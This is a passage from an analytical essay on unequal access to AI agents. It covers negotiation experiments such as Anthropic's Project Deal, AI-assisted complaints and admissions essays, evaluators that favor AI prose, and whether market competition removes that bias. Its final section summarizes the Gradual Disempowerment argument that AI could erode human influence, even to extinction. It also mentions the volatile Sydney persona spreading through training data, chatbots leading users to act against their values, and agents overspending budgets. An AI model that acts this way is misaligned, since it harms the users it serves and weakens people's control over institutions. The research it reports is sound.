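The seller's model affected the discount much more than the buyer's did. Changing the seller's model moved the average discount by up to 14.9 percent of the retail price when the buyer used GPT-3.5, while changing the buyer's model moved it by only 2.6 percent when the seller used GPT-3.5. If those percentages held for a $200 chair, the restorer's choice of agent could be worth about $30 to her, and her customer's choice about $5 to him.

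Buyers' agents with larger budgets settled for smaller discounts, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. A user with little money who sets a tight limit might therefore get a better price than a richer user of the same agent. This depends on the agent keeping to the limit, and some agents went over budget or paid more than the retail price.

Zhu and colleagues gave their agents standard instructions, but real users will write their own. Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) kept the model the same and had different people write the prompts for the agents that negotiated for them. The results varied more than when people negotiated with each other directly, according to *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025). *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) describes the agents as amplifying the differences between the people behind them. It also cites a competition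 with 286 prompt writers and 182,812 negotiations, in which Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) identified prompting strategy as a central influence on the results. If these results hold generally, giving everyone the same model would leave a gap between people who are good at instructing it and people who are not.

### Losing without noticing

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested AI agents of unequal capability in a market for people's real belongings. In December 2025, the company gave 69 employees $100 each, and its model Claude interviewed them about what they wanted to sell and buy. Agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals for a week without consulting anyone. The company ran four versions of the market at once, two of which used only Claude Opus 4.5, then its most advanced model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model.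 The employees exchanged goods based on one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.1 more |
| Price received as a seller | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid as a buyer | $2.45 lower |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 points higher (not statistically significant) |
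| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher (not statistically significant) |

The price differences are large, given that the median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer and seller agreed on $65 for a broken bicycle when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did. The estimates are imperfect because the agents chose their own trading partners, so some of Opus's advantage may come from finding better opportunities.

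People on the losing side mostly didn't notice. Participants saw their results from all four markets before answering a survey, but did not know which model had represented them. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku. A split that uneven could easily arise by chance in such a small group, so a larger survey might find that people can tell the difference. A restorer who saw only her own sales would have less to compare, and might decide that demand for chairs was low and keep the weaker agent.

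Instructions had little effect in this experiment. Sellers who asked for aggressive negotiation got about $6 more for their items, but nearly all of that came from higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for it did not pay less. In a sequel, Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees at six offices sent agents to trade books. The company then reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

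Anthropic acknowledges the tension with the results of Imas, Lee and Misra. Part of the explanation may be that Claude interviewed every participant in *Project Deal* and used the answers to set up the agent, so people who are bad at writing prompts may have lost less than they would have by writing their own. But an agent doesn't learn much from a five-minute chat. In *Project Swap*, the agents' rankings of books matched their users' on 61 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Anthropic also sells both models used in *Project Deal*, so it has an interest in showing that the more expensive one gets better results.

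### Who uses AI help

Estimates of how many people use AI depend heavily on the question and the date. *The adoption and efficacy of large language models in US consumer financial complaints* (Shin, Kim and Shin, 2026) cites surveys that put use of ChatGPT at 18 percent of Americans in July 2023 and 23 percent in February 2024. Another American survey, about generative AI in general, found 39 percent. In Denmark, up to 65 percent of marketing specialists and journalists had used ChatGPT by the start of 2024. These figures are more than two years old, and they count chatbot users, many of whom may never have used an agent.

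Sharp and colleagues note that ChatGPT has grown rapidly in low- and middle-income countries, far more than earlier and more technical AI tools did, and take this as a sign that plain-language interfaces lower the skill barrier. They also say that automated negotiation and large-scale delegation are largely unmeasured. They suggest tracking the use of agents by income and region, and comparing free and premium agents on the same tasks. Until someone does this, the size of the gap in access to capable agents must be inferred mostly from chatbots.

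Language can create inequality even among people who all have access to a capable agent. If a model works worse in the restorer's first language than in English, she has to accept weaker letters or write her instructions in a language she knows less well. She would lose more in a negotiation, where her agent might misread an offer, than in a letter she can check before sending.

Disability could make an agent more or less valuable. Sharp and colleagues list it among the inequalities that may interact with access to agents, but don't explain how. An agent that operates websites could help a blind person fill in a badly designed form. If the site blocks agents, that person may be unable to use the service at all, whereas most users would lose only some convenience.

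### Where AI help has narrowed gaps

People who start with a disadvantage can benefit most from AI help. Shin and colleagues studied 1,134,512 complaints that Americans sent to the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau between 2015 and March 2024. Using detection software, they found that the share probably written by AI rose from close to zero before ChatGPT to 9.8 percent by March 2024. Financial firms granted relief, such as a refund, for 49.3 percent of the complaints that AI had probably written and 39.9 percent of those that people had probably written themselves.

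People who use AI may differ from those who don't, so the researchers also used neighborhood differences in internet access and in the share of residents who speak a language other than English at home, both of which predict AI use. If neither factor affects a firm's decision except through AI use, the researchers could isolate the effect of AI, which they estimated at 6.9 percentage points (confidence interval 4.9 to 8.9). Supporting this assumption, they found no significant link between the two factors and relief before AI writing tools became available.

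People who were otherwise less likely to get relief were more likely to use AI. Use rose first in neighborhoods where more residents spoke another language at home, then evened out. In three experiments with 1,010 people playing complaint handlers, AI editing improved the chances of relief without changing the facts. The gain came from human readers responding to clearer presentation, so it didn't depend on an AI evaluator that prefers AI prose. People in neighborhoods with poor internet access were less likely to benefit.

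In *Whose ChatGPT?*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) analyzed about 1.14 million posts that 16,791 students at a public university in the United States wrote for course assignments. They measured readability, vocabulary range and sentence complexity. Students with a language disadvantage, such as those who didn't speak English at home, had written worse than their peers by these measures. From October 2023 to March 2024, these students improved by an average of 0.088 standard deviations more than their peers, enough to close some of the gaps. But among them, those from low-income families improved by about 0.025 standard deviations less than the others. The researchers saw no significant change in grades. They did not measure who used AI, so they can't be certain that it caused the changes in writing.

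*Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment in which AI help raised the rated quality of public comments on a proposed government policy, regardless of the writer's education. Less-educated people did not gain more than others, but the researchers suggest that the same gain could matter more to them if it makes their comments good enough for officials to take seriously.

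If AI improves everyone's work equally, the effect on each group depends on whether places are limited. Suppose the quality of comments follows a bell curve, less-educated writers average half a standard deviation lower, and officials take seriously any comment at least one standard deviation above the more-educated group's average. About 15.9 percent of the more-educated group and 6.7 percent of the less-educated group meet that threshold. If AI help raises everyone's comments by half a standard deviation, the shares become 30.9 and 15.9 percent. The selection ratio, which is the less-educated group's share divided by the more-educated group's, improves from 0.42 to 0.51, even though the gap widens from 9 points to 15. If officials instead have time for only a fixed number of comments, the threshold rises with the average quality, and both groups' shares return to their original levels.

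AI help narrowed a gap in consumer complaints, perhaps partly because a refund to one customer, unlike a job offer to one applicant, doesn't obviously reduce another's chances of getting one.

### College admissions essays

Poorer applicants to one American university used AI more than richer applicants, but it seems to have served them worse. In *The Digital Divide in Generative AI*, Lee, Borchers and colleagues (2026) studied 81,663 applications to a highly selective, engineering-focused university over five admission cycles ending in 2024. They estimated the share of AI-like text in each essay by comparing its wording with that of model-written essays and older human essays. They treated a waived application fee as a sign of low income.

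In the 2024 cycle, the estimated AI share averaged 10.2 percent for applicants with a fee waiver and 8.0 percent for the rest. About 40 percent of each group showed no detectable use. The groups differed in heavy use, which the researchers found in 22.7 percent of essays from applicants with waivers and 18.7 percent of essays from the rest.

Applicants whose essays had more AI-like text were less likely to be admitted, and the difference was larger for poorer applicants. At an estimated AI share of 13 percent, applicants without a waiver had about 11 percent lower odds of admission than similar applicants who used no AI, while those with a waiver had about 22 percent lower odds. These comparisons control for grades, test scores and type of school, among other factors. Shorter essays accounted for about a fifth to a quarter of the difference between the groups. The other style features the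 researchers measured did not explain the rest.

The gap in results widened over the same period. Before ChatGPT, the university admitted or waitlisted 12.9 percent of applicants with waivers and 23.6 percent of the others. In the 2024 cycle, the figures were 12.3 and 26.3 percent, so the ratio of the first rate to the second fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

AI may not have caused any of this. Applicants who were weaker in ways the data do not record may also have relied more on AI. The pandemic hurt poorer students' schooling more, and in June 2023 the Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions. The two groups' results had already begun to diverge in 2022, before ChatGPT was released, which undermines the comparison over time.

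Lee and colleagues suggest two possible reasons for the penalty, if it is real. Poorer students may use simpler prompts and leave more visible traces of AI in their essays, or readers may be more suspicious of polished prose from an applicant whose other papers don't match it. Either reason would be consistent with the different result for complaints, because a complaint handler mainly needs a clear account of what went wrong, while an admissions reader wants to learn about the writer. The unassisted applicants did better here, whereas an AI-favoring evaluator would put them at a disadvantage. An applicant who doesn't know whether a person or a model will read her essay can't tell whether to avoid the penalty for using AI or the one for not using it.

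### How group averages dilute the harm

Even a large penalty for unassisted people can look small in a comparison of social groups, because each group contains both assisted and unassisted people. Suppose that at each stage, or gate, of a selection process, assisted people have a 36 percent chance of passing and unassisted people have a 30 percent chance. In Group A, 70 percent of people use AI, compared with 40 percent in Group B. The groups are otherwise alike.

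Multiplying the pass rates at five gates gives 605 people who pass all five per 100,000 assisted people, compared with 243 per 100,000 unassisted people, a selection ratio of 0.40. The same calculation gives 496 per 100,000 people in Group A and 388 per 100,000 in Group B, a ratio of 0.78.

If *r* is the selection ratio between unassisted and assisted individuals, and *a* and *b* are the shares of Groups A and B that use AI, the ratio between the groups is

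(*b* + (1 − *b*)*r*) / (*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*)

| Gates | Ratio between individuals | Ratio between groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.66 |

The ratio between individuals falls below the four-fifths rule's 0.8 threshold at the second gate, but the ratio between groups stays above it until the fifth. With more gates, the ratio between individuals approaches zero, while the ratio between groups never falls below 40/70, or about 0.57, because assisted members of Group B pass as often as assisted members of Group A.

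Closing the gap in AI use between the groups would hide the harm from an auditor who compared them. If 70 percent of Group B also used AI, the groups would pass equally often, but the 30 percent of each group who still wrote for themselves would have the same 0.40 ratio after five gates.

### When the assistant must match the evaluator

The example so far assumes that evaluators favor AI-written text whichever model wrote it. Suppose instead that each evaluator favors only text from its own model, that three models are equally common among AI users, and that all five gates use the same one. Two-thirds of AI users then have a different model from the one the gates use, and they pass at the same 30 percent rate as people who wrote for themselves.

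People with the right assistant keep their full advantage over everyone else, who pass all five gates at 0.40 times their rate. But they now make up only 23 percent of Group A and 13 percent of Group B, so the ratio between the groups rises to 0.89. The gap between the groups narrows even though more people are at a disadvantage than before.

If each gate instead uses one of the three models at random, an AI user with a single assistant passes 32 percent of gates on average, and 336 of every 100,000 such users pass all five. Among people who subscribe to all three models and know which one each evaluator uses, 605 of every 100,000 still pass all five. The advantage of having AI shrinks, and much of the remaining advantage goes to people who can pay for several assistants and find out which one to use.

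There is little evidence for such a strong own-model preference. Żatuchin detected none in older models, which implies that an assistant that didn't match the evaluator would have helped nearly as much as one that did. Popov's results for 2026 models were mixed. Claude marked down its own family's texts, and with a judge like that, using a matching assistant could even hurt.

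## Whether market competition would remove the preference

Unequal access to AI help matters only as long as evaluators keep rewarding that help. If Gary Becker's argument in *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) applies to them, competition will gradually weaken the evaluators whose bias makes them lose good people.

### Becker's argument

Becker treated prejudice as a taste that an employer will pay to indulge. Suppose workshops pay assisted furniture restorers $50,000 a year, and some owners will hire equally good unassisted ones only for $47,000 or less. An unbiased owner can hire unassisted restorers for $47,500 and save $2,500 on each. Unbiased owners therefore make more profit, expand and hire more unassisted restorers, until competition among these owners raises the restorers' pay to $50,000. The biased owners who survive employ only assisted restorers, and their bias no longer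 lowers anyone's pay.

Lang and Lehmann (2011), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, review this theory and the attempts to repair it. The theory holds only if workers are equally productive, the labor market has no other flaws, and enough unbiased employers are free to enter and expand. The disfavored group's pay must also fall for a while, because the lower wages attract unbiased employers.

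If workers sort themselves in this way, pay should depend on the least prejudiced employers and hardly at all on the average one. Lang and Lehmann describe a test by Charles and Guryan (2008), who compared American states. The wage gap between Black and other workers was larger in states where prejudice at the 10th percentile, the level that only a tenth of people fall below, was higher. Prejudice at the median and the 90th percentile had no relation to the gap. But the theory fits changes over time less well, because measured prejudice fell fairly steadily for decades and the wage gap did not.

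Becker's employer knowingly pays to indulge a bias he enjoys. An employer whose screening model favors AI prose gets no pleasure from the bias and would presumably drop it if he knew what it cost him.

### Search, posted wages and beliefs

Looking for work takes time, which weakens the competition for disfavored workers. In a model by Dan Black (1995), a share θ of employers never hire one group, and workers find out only by asking. Members of that group must then search 1/(1 − θ) times as much for each real offer, which is 11 percent more if a tenth of employers are closed to them and twice as much if half are. They therefore accept worse offers, and even unbiased employers can pay them less. Lang and Lehmann calculate that at least a quarter of jobs would have to be closed to Black men to explain how long these men stay unemployed, and they consider it unrealistic that strong human prejudice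 is that widespread. A share that high is easier to imagine for AI evaluators if a few vendors supply most employers.

In Black's model, new unbiased firms can still drive out biased ones in the long run. Rosén's *Search, Bargaining, and Employer Discrimination* (2003) found that they may not. In her model, workers search for jobs and bargain over pay. Discriminating firms pay the disfavored group less and apply stricter hiring criteria to it, and the most profitable firms have some taste for discrimination. New entrants and takeovers therefore don't guarantee that the wage gap disappears.

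In an earlier model by Rosén (1997), employers with no prejudice can come to prefer one group. Workers know better than employers how well they fit a job. People who rarely get offers apply even for jobs that fit them badly, so employers learn to expect a worse fit from that group and choose others, which makes offers to the group even rarer. Applied to AI, this could favor unassisted people. A restorer who writes ten letters by hand probably chooses the ten museums carefully, so employers would have reason to expect a better fit from her than from an applicant whose AI agent applies everywhere.

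Becker's mechanism fails in the model by Lang and colleagues because firms post wages in advance. A firm must pay the posted wage to whomever it hires, so it can't save money by hiring people whom others reject. Suppose every worker produces $100,000 a year, and employers favor assisted applicants only to break ties. Unassisted workers would lose every tie, so they avoid jobs that attract assisted applicants. If the better-paying firms average one applicant each, the model's formulas give a wage of about $58,200 there and $36,800 at the firms where unassisted people apply. Both kinds of firm expect the same profit, about $26,400, so neither gains by changing its wage. The wage gap remains even when more firms enter, and assisted workers earn less than they would without the discrimination.

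This result depends on features that job markets may lack. Lang and Lehmann point out that workers in the model can apply for only one job at a time. If they could apply for several, an employer might prefer the people others pass over, since they are more likely to accept. The model also wrongly predicts shorter unemployment for the disfavored group. If both groups are equally good on average, and their fit for each job varies smoothly and in the same way, the discriminatory outcome cannot last. Real applicants probably vary this way, but an LLM judge that gives many of them the top score would bring back the ties.

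Beliefs can also sustain a disadvantage. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) presents a model in which employers' beliefs about a group and that group's productivity determine each other. For example, suppose museums want trained restorers but can judge applicants only by a short test, which 80 percent of trained and 30 percent of untrained people pass. A museum gains $10,000 by hiring a trained person and loses $10,000 by hiring an untrained one. A tenth of people train out of interest, and half of the rest would train if it improved their job prospects enough.

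If museums expect only a tenth of unassisted people to have trained, then by their estimate 23 percent of those who pass the test are trained. They hire none of them, so training doesn't pay, and only a tenth train. If museums expect 55 percent of assisted people to have trained, about 77 percent of those who pass are trained. Museums hire them, and 55 percent find training worthwhile. Both expectations turn out to be correct. A museum that hired unassisted people who passed the test would lose about $5,400 on each one, so in this case an employer that tries to end the disadvantage does worse than its competitors.

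A biased evaluator could create the low expectation. In laboratory experiments by Dianat, Echenique and Yariv (2021), subsidies for hiring a disfavored group nearly eliminated discrimination. Discrimination returned to its initial level once most of the subsidies ended, partly because beliefs changed slowly. Replacing a screening model might remove a bias faster than changing people's beliefs would, provided the new model isn't trained on the old one's decisions.

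### Do firms that discriminate fail?

The most direct evidence comes from Pager (2016), *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?* In 2004, she and her colleagues sent matched teams of Black, white and Latino men with equivalent résumés to apply in person for jobs at 170 New York businesses. Six years later, after the financial crisis, she traced 139 of the businesses in a commercial database. Of the 33 that had treated the Black applicant worse, 36 percent had closed, compared with 17 percent of the other 106. The odds of closing were about three times as high for the firms that had discriminated, and adjusting for size, assets and industry hardly changed this.

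The percentages amount to about 12 closures in one group and 18 in the other, so a few businesses could change the result a lot. Pager also warns that discrimination may not have caused the closures, since employers who hire on gut feeling may also make poor decisions about investment and finance. This explanation seems likely, because passing over some good applicants for routine jobs would rarely cost enough to double a firm's chance of failure.

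Studies of women's employment give mixed support. Hellerstein, Neumark and Troske (2002), whose work Pager summarizes, found that manufacturing plants with more women were more profitable, especially if they had market power. But over five years, those plants did not grow faster or change owners in the way the theory predicts. A 2014 study by Weber and Zulehner, reported in IndustryWeek's *Companies That Discriminate Fail (Eventually)*, found that companies that employed fewer women than their industry's average tended to have lower survival rates.

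Deregulation is another test because it exposes protected firms to competition. Pager cites two studies of wages after deregulation, by Peoples and Saunders (1993) and Black and Strahan (2001), but argues that such evidence is hard to interpret. Many things affect relative wages, including which workers stay in an industry, and a narrower wage gap does not show what discrimination had been costing employers.

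All of this evidence concerns race and sex. Nobody appears to have tested whether firms with AI-favoring evaluators do worse, and such a test would be difficult for the same reason that a small bias can survive competition.

### What a small bias costs the chooser

Suppose an employer has one vacancy and two candidates, one assisted and one unassisted. Ability follows the same bell curve in both groups, with a standard deviation of 1. The employer's model measures ability perfectly, except that it adds *b* to the assisted candidate's score. When *b* is 0.2, the unassisted candidate gets the job only if she is better by more than 0.2.

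The difference between the two candidates' abilities also follows a bell curve, centered on zero, with a standard deviation of √2. Near zero, the height of that curve is 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. The bias changes the outcome only when the unassisted candidate is better by less than *b*, and the chance of this is roughly the width of that strip times its height:

chance she loses ≈ 0.28 × *b*

When this happens, she is better by anything from zero to *b*, so the employer gives up about *b*/2 on average:

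quality the employer loses per hire ≈ 0.28 × *b* × *b*/2 = 0.14 × *b*²

Her loss grows in proportion to the bias, and the employer's grows with the square of the bias. The table gives exact values, and its last column compares the employer's loss with the average benefit of choosing the better of two candidates over a random one, which is 0.564 standard deviations.

| Bias | Unassisted candidate's chance | Quality lost per hire | Share of the benefit of choosing |
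|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 47.2% | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| 0.2 | 44.4% | 0.006 | 1.0% |
| 0.4 | 38.9% | 0.022 | 3.9% |
| 0.8 | 28.6% | 0.083 | 14.8% |

Suppose a standard deviation of ability is worth $20,000 a year to the employer, and the job is worth $10,000 a year more to the restorer than her next-best option. A bias of 0.2 costs her about $560 on average and the employer about $110. A bias of 0.1 costs her about $280 and the employer about $28. Competition penalizes the employer only for its own loss, so it does little to remove biases that still matter to the people they disadvantage.

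Strict cutoffs enlarge the effect of a small bias on unassisted people, but they add little to the quality the employer loses because of it. If half of a large pool are assisted and the employer accepts the top 5 percent by score, a bias of 0.2 standard deviations lets in unassisted people at about two-thirds the rate of assisted people. The average quality of those accepted falls by only about 0.01 standard deviations, from 2.06 to 2.05 above the pool's average.

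Imperfect measurement also reduces the employer's loss from the bias, because the people displaced are less clearly better than their replacements. If the model's scores contain as much random error as real variation in ability, a bias of 0.2 reduces the unassisted candidate's chance to 46 percent, and the employer loses only 0.002.

These figures assume the bias is small, which may be wrong, since nobody knows how much real ability it takes to outweigh AI prose. If the bias were 0.8, the employer would lose about $1,700 per hire each year, and competitive pressure to remove the preference would be much stronger.

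### Why employers may not notice

An employer sees how its hires perform but never learns how the people it rejected would have performed. Xu and colleagues point out that when a screen rejects a qualified applicant, the employer loses that person permanently, but when it accepts an unqualified one, the employer spends interview time on them and may notice the mistake.

The performance of the people hired does give some evidence of the bias. In the two-candidate example, a bias of 0.2 means that unassisted people have to be better to be hired, so unassisted hires are on average 0.13 standard deviations better than assisted hires. But even if an employer measured everyone's performance perfectly and knew who had used AI, it would need about 1,300 hires for an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, and few workshops or museums will ever hire that many restorers.

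The employer could instead choose applicants at random for some vacancies and observe the results. If it did this for 5 percent of its hires, it would lose the whole benefit of selection in those cases, an average loss of 0.028 standard deviations per hire across all hires. This is five times the loss from the bias itself, so removing the bias would take five years to make up for a one-year trial.

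When an employer buys the tool from a vendor, the vendor has the texts and the scores but may never learn how the hires turned out. The employer has the performance records but often can't inspect the model.

Becker's mechanism needs some employers to be less biased than the rest, but rivals who buy similar tools make the same mistakes, so none falls behind. If they all lose 0.006 standard deviations per hire, their costs rise together and the loss doesn't appear in anyone's market share.

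Competition among buyers would do even less to remove the preference in shopping assistants. A café chain that keeps buying slightly worse repairs might eventually lose money to a rival. A person whose assistant keeps recommending slightly worse chairs faces no such pressure, and would have to buy the other chair as well to discover the mistake.

### What could still correct it

Employers can find the bias without hiring anyone by testing the model on human-written and AI-polished versions of the same applications, as Xu and colleagues did with résumés. They can then apply one of the cheap fixes from those experiments. With the values above, an employer that pays $1,000 for the test and fix would recover the money after nine hires if the bias is 0.2, and after 36 if it is 0.1.

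A large buyer has a much stronger incentive. A company that makes 5,000 hires a year would gain about $560,000 a year by removing a bias of 0.2. It could also refuse to buy a tool that fails the test, and smaller customers would benefit if the vendor then fixed the tool for everyone.

Vendors compete on accuracy, but accuracy figures may not reveal a small bias. If a tool otherwise ranks candidates perfectly, a bias of 0.2 makes it pick the wrong person in 5.6 percent of pairs that include one assisted and one unassisted candidate, and buyers would probably notice. If its scores contain as much random error as real variation, it picks the better candidate in 75.0 percent of pairs without the bias and 74.8 percent with it, so a vendor would gain little from advertising that it had removed the bias. Competition on accuracy should therefore work best against large biases, or small ones that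 a customer specifically tests for.

Biased tools also create an opportunity for other employers. In the two-candidate example, the rejected unassisted candidates are on average 0.13 standard deviations better than the rejected assisted ones. A second employer that hires from the rejected candidates and can't otherwise tell them apart does better by choosing someone who wrote her own letter. It gains much more than the 0.006 that the first employer would gain by correcting its tool. This is close to Becker's original argument, and it works as long as the second employer can find these people and doesn't use the same model to choose among them.

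### When dealing with machines costs less

Sometimes a buyer has good reason to prefer an AI agent. Suppose it costs a café chain $15 in staff time to arrange a repair with the restorer by telephone, and $1 to arrange it with her rival's agent. If their work and prices are the same, choosing the rival saves $14 per repair. Choosing the rival for that reason isn't an AI-favoring preference as defined here, because lower handling costs are a real merit of the rival's offer, but it excludes her in the same way.

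Competition would strengthen this preference. A chain that ignored the difference and sent her 1,000 repairs a year would spend $14,000 more than a chain that took it into account. If purchasing software had overlooked handling costs, its developer would have a reason to add them. If the software overestimated the extra cost of dealing with her at $20 per repair, when it was really $14, competition would at best reduce her disadvantage to $14.

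The restorer could offer a $14 discount, or use a standard order form that reduces the chain's work. But each supplier who switches to an agent may make the remaining human suppliers more expensive to deal with. If the chain spends $50,000 a year on a telephone desk for human suppliers, the desk adds $10 to the cost of each repair when it handles 5,000 repairs a year, and $50 when it handles 1,000. A chain under pressure to cut costs may close the desk.

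Small differences in cost can also have large effects on income. The posted-wage model of Lang and colleagues gives nearly the same result whether employers slightly dislike a group or its members are slightly less productive. If buyers post a fixed price for a repair and can't vary it by supplier, a small extra cost of dealing with unassisted sellers could push them toward the buyers who pay least. Correcting the evaluators' taste in prose would not help these sellers, because the buyers would be responding to a real cost.

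## From exclusion of individuals to loss of human influence

If the café chain closes its telephone desk, the furniture restorer loses a customer to somebody else, but people still own the chain, work in it and eat there. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a loss that would reach nearly everybody, in which people as a whole slowly stop shaping the economy, culture and the state.

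Kulveit also co-wrote the reply to Yu about AI–AI bias, but this argument doesn't depend on AI systems preferring one another. In it, AI replaces people because it is cheaper or better at the work. Institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions need human work, attention and consent. Kulveit writes in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches* that civilization serves people mostly because people are useful to it. The importance of this need for people is easy to miss because every society so far has had it.

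### Three systems that have needed people

Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of US GDP, and labor's share of GDP has stayed near 60 percent for more than a century. Firms make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. If AI did most of the work, people would lose both that purchasing power and the ability to threaten a strike. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to push firms toward this, since a company that insists on close human oversight would fall behind one that doesn't. Early wage growth could be misleading, because in a simplified model they present, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before automation is complete.

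Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as something that evolves, with ideas, customs and stories competing to spread. Until now all of these needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and read would loosen that limit and favor whatever AI can easily understand and pass on. Search rankings that place AI-written text higher are a small example. Kulveit and colleagues' own example is Sydney, a volatile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behavior in models from other companies. Kulveit and colleagues consider the actual harm small.

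States have needed citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. States that get most of their revenue from oil depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. If a government gets 60 percent of its revenue from taxes on work, a strike by half of all workers would cost it 30 percent of its revenue for as long as the strike lasted. If most of its revenue came from taxes on AI profits and only 10 percent from taxes on work, the same strike would cost it 5 percent. Police and soldiers can also refuse orders, which automated forces might never do.

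Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than before, but influence less and less of what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for instance because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

### How each system weakens the others

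The three systems can protect one another, as when states regulate markets or public opinion restrains governments, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that such influence works in either direction. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape policy and public attitudes. Firms that profit from replacing workers could pay for lobbying and advertising that make replacement easier, and would then have more money for both. A government with AI surveillance could make it harder for workers and voters to organize. And if people came to see handing decisions to AI as normal, they would have less reason to vote or spend against it.

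Fixing the problem in one system can also move it to another. Suppose a state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income. People could again buy what they want, but they would depend on payments from a state that no longer needed their work. Similarly, a state with the power to protect people from AI-made propaganda would have more control over what they hear.

### Exclusion and disempowerment compared

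Both processes can cost the restorer influence. Let *H* be the share of society's decisions that people still shape, and *s* the share of that human influence that one group holds. The group's influence is then

*H* × *s*

Suppose unassisted people are 30 percent of the population and start with a proportional share, so *H* is 1 and *s* is 0.30. If biased evaluators cut *s* to 0.15, the group's influence halves and other people gain what it lost. If AI systems take over half of all decisions, *H* falls to 0.5 and the group's influence also halves, but so does everyone else's. Nobody can put real numbers on *H*, but the distinction matters. Preferences in hiring, ranking and purchasing directly lower *s*. They would lower *H* only if four further claims held:

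1. Exclusion reaches people in general, and not only those who are too poor or unwilling to use AI.
2. Acting through an AI agent costs people influence, so delegating does not simply restore what exclusion took away.
3. Institutions redesign themselves for machines, until people can no longer deal with them directly.
4. Going back becomes so costly that people can't do it even when they want to.

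Kulveit and colleagues do not start from biased evaluators, so these claims are a reconstruction of what would connect the two arguments.

### Does exclusion reach people in general?

So far, exclusion looks partial. The models in the older experiments shared a bias toward AI text, so even a cheap tool would remove some of the disadvantage. AI help has also narrowed some gaps, as it seems to have done in consumer complaints. Exclusion would become general if the best models were no longer for sale, as in the closed-agent scenario, or if AI did the work itself and employers needed neither the restorer nor her rival.

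A fall in labor's share of income would be one sign of this. Kulveit and colleagues cite a steady share of 60 percent, but that figure mostly covers years before capable agents existed.

### Does acting through AI cost people influence?

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for a related loss in ordinary chatbot use. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*, and the other two work at Anthropic, whose model Claude they studied. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person holds false beliefs about it, makes value judgments that aren't authentically their own, or acts against their own values. For instance, someone who cares about a forest but has little time might have an AI write a public comment that misstates their view.

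Claude models rated 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. For each kind of distortion, fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed severe potential. About 270 conversations, or 0.018 percent, showed signs that people had actually acted against their values, such as regret over a message the AI had written. The true figure is probably higher, because people who regret following advice may never tell the chatbot.

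Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8 percent) than in software development (under 1 percent). Among conversations with user feedback, it seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not establish why. Users also gave conversations with moderate or severe potential a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models on such ratings could make the problem worse.

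These findings mostly concern advice to individuals, and they don't show whether people who send agents into markets lose influence there. Sharma and colleagues describe how that could happen. Teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone, while producing work that differs systematically from what people would have chosen on their own. The economy would then drift away from human values even if every team included a person.

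Agents' departures from what their users want matter much more when they are systematic. Suppose every resident of a town has an agent, and 60 percent want human-run workshops to repair their furniture while 40 percent want AI-run ones. If the agents choose the wrong kind of workshop for one resident in five at random, human-run workshops still receive 56 percent of the orders. If the same number of mistakes all favor AI-run workshops, human-run ones receive only 40 percent, even though most residents prefer them. The residents have then lost influence as a group, although each of them has an agent.

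An AI-favoring preference that all the agents share would cause mistakes of this kind. A small preference would not be enough by itself, since a shift of 5 points would still leave human-run workshops with 55 percent. The experiments on shared taste also tested descriptions, and a preference for AI prose may not extend to AI-run workshops.

### Are institutions redesigning themselves for machines?

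Kulveit and colleagues imagine parts of culture that people can enter only through AI, much as people now need lawyers to deal with the legal system. They also expect laws to become too complex for citizens to follow without help.

Many employers use AI to screen and interview applicants, but many websites try to keep users' AI agents out. Pattison and colleagues report that platforms often secretly block agents or degrade their access, and that the internet company Cloudflare offers everyone a free blocking tool. So institutions are using AI themselves while still expecting the people they deal with to act without it. This puts those people at a disadvantage, but the institutions still have to accept human customers.

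That could change if agents gained a broad right of access, as Pattison and colleagues propose for the benefit of users. Once most customers sent agents, a firm would have less reason to maintain pages and forms that a person can use. The right could therefore speed up the redesign that shuts out people without agents.

### Could people reverse it?

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they lose their influence over the direction of civilization and permanently lack any realistic way to restore it. Dependence on AI doesn't meet that standard by itself.

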